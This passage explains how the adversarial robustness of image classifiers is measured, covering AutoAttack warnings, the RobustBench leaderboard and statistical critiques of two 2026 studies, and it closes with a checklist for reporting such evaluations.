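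AutoAttack also prints a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points (20 images on the CIFAR-10 test set) after the gradient attacks. Croce and colleagues added the warning because of the k-Winners-Take-All model, whose accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when they gave Square Attack 30 restarts instead of one. The leaderboard flags entries that trigger the warning and invites adaptive attacks on them. A separate column gives each model's lowest accuracy from any evaluation.

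The warning appears only if Square Attack succeeds where the gradient attacks fail. If both optimise the wrong objective, as they did on the dummy-class defence, it may not appear.

Researchers can use the same collection of models to test new attacks. Before it existed, they mostly used the models from Mądry's group and TRADES. Croce and colleagues argue that two models per dataset are too few and that some attacks may have become overfitted to them. On the CIFAR-10 model from Mądry's group, the best and second-best attacks were only 0.03 percentage points apart, or three images.

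By 2021 the leaderboard had 63 entries for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. In 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* listed a WideResNet-94-16 in first place on CIFAR-10, a WideResNet-70-16 on CIFAR-100 and a Swin-L on ImageNet.

The leaderboard doesn't show how much clean accuracy each defence gives up. *VanillaBench* (2026) points out that the leaderboard includes only robust models, and reports that the loss is still substantial, especially on CIFAR-100. A comparison of defences should therefore include an undefended network with the same architecture.

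### Two recent comparisons

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* replaces the last layer of existing robust models with one that compares distances to typical examples of each class. Under a shortened version of AutoAttack, the original models score about 0.5 points higher than on the leaderboard, which the paper attributes to a few borderline images that survive the shortened attack. The choice of images could also contribute, because the paper uses only 2,500 images, a quarter of the CIFAR test set. Running the full attack on the same images would separate the two effects.

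The paper argues that the offset doesn't affect comparisons, because every model is treated the same way. This is reasonable for two ordinary adversarially trained models but not for the new layer, which the paper describes as having obfuscated gradients. The attack on that layer uses substitute models to get around them. On the best CIFAR-10 model, the new layer raised measured robust accuracy from 74.1% to 76.4%. The same gain would appear if the attack failed to find adversarial examples for another 2.3% of the images on the new layer, and the 0.5-point offset on the original models doesn't show how likely that is.

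The ImageNet results show that a ranking can be fragile. On 5,000 images, the first-ranked model had a robust accuracy of 58.3% and the sixth-ranked model had 58.5%, a difference of ten images. The standard error of each figure is 0.7 percentage points.

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) studies transfer attacks, which create adversarial examples on one model (the surrogate) and try them on another. The researchers collected 71 defended CIFAR-10 models and 21 defended ImageNet models from RobustBench. They set aside a few as surrogates and excluded any that didn't work with all nine attacks, which left 66 CIFAR-10 models and 17 ImageNet models as targets.

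Attacks on defended models usually did better when the surrogate was also defended. The defended CIFAR-10 models had an average error rate of 12.28% without an attack. The best attack using undefended surrogates raised this to 16.89%, and the best attack using a defended one raised it to 29.47%. Earlier benchmarks used only undefended surrogates, so they greatly underestimated how well transfer attacks work on defended models. The error rates are averages over 66 models, so they don't show whether most models lost about 17 points of accuracy or a few lost far more.

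Fenaux and colleagues also conclude that the surrogate's robustness hardly matters, because its correlation with the success of each of the nine attacks was between −0.5 and 0.5. But each correlation comes from only ten surrogates. With so few, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the experiment can't rule out a moderate effect.

### A reporting checklist

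| Part of the study | What to report |
|---|---|
| Models | The exact checkpoint, its clean accuracy, the defence family it belongs to, an undefended baseline, and every excluded model with the reason |
| Threat model | The exact value of ε (8/255 or 0.031) and the range of valid pixel values |
| Images | How many there are, how the evaluator chose them, and their positions in the test set |
| Attack | The library and version, loss, step-size rule, starting points, number of restarts, and any changes for a particular model |
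| Computation | The maximum number of forward and backward passes per image, the number actually used, and any passes spent on tuning |
| Randomness | The seeds, the result of each run, and the pooled result |
| Individual images | Whether each attack succeeded on each image in each run, with the adversarial examples saved for checking |
| Results across models | Every model's result, the median change, and the models with the largest changes |
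| Paired comparisons | The number of images that only one attack broke, for each attack, and the number of comparisons made |
| Reliability | Any warnings from AutoAttack, the adaptive attacks tried, and the lowest accuracy that anyone has published for the model |
| Rankings | Certified accuracy where it exists, and otherwise the reasons for believing that the attack worked about equally well on both models |
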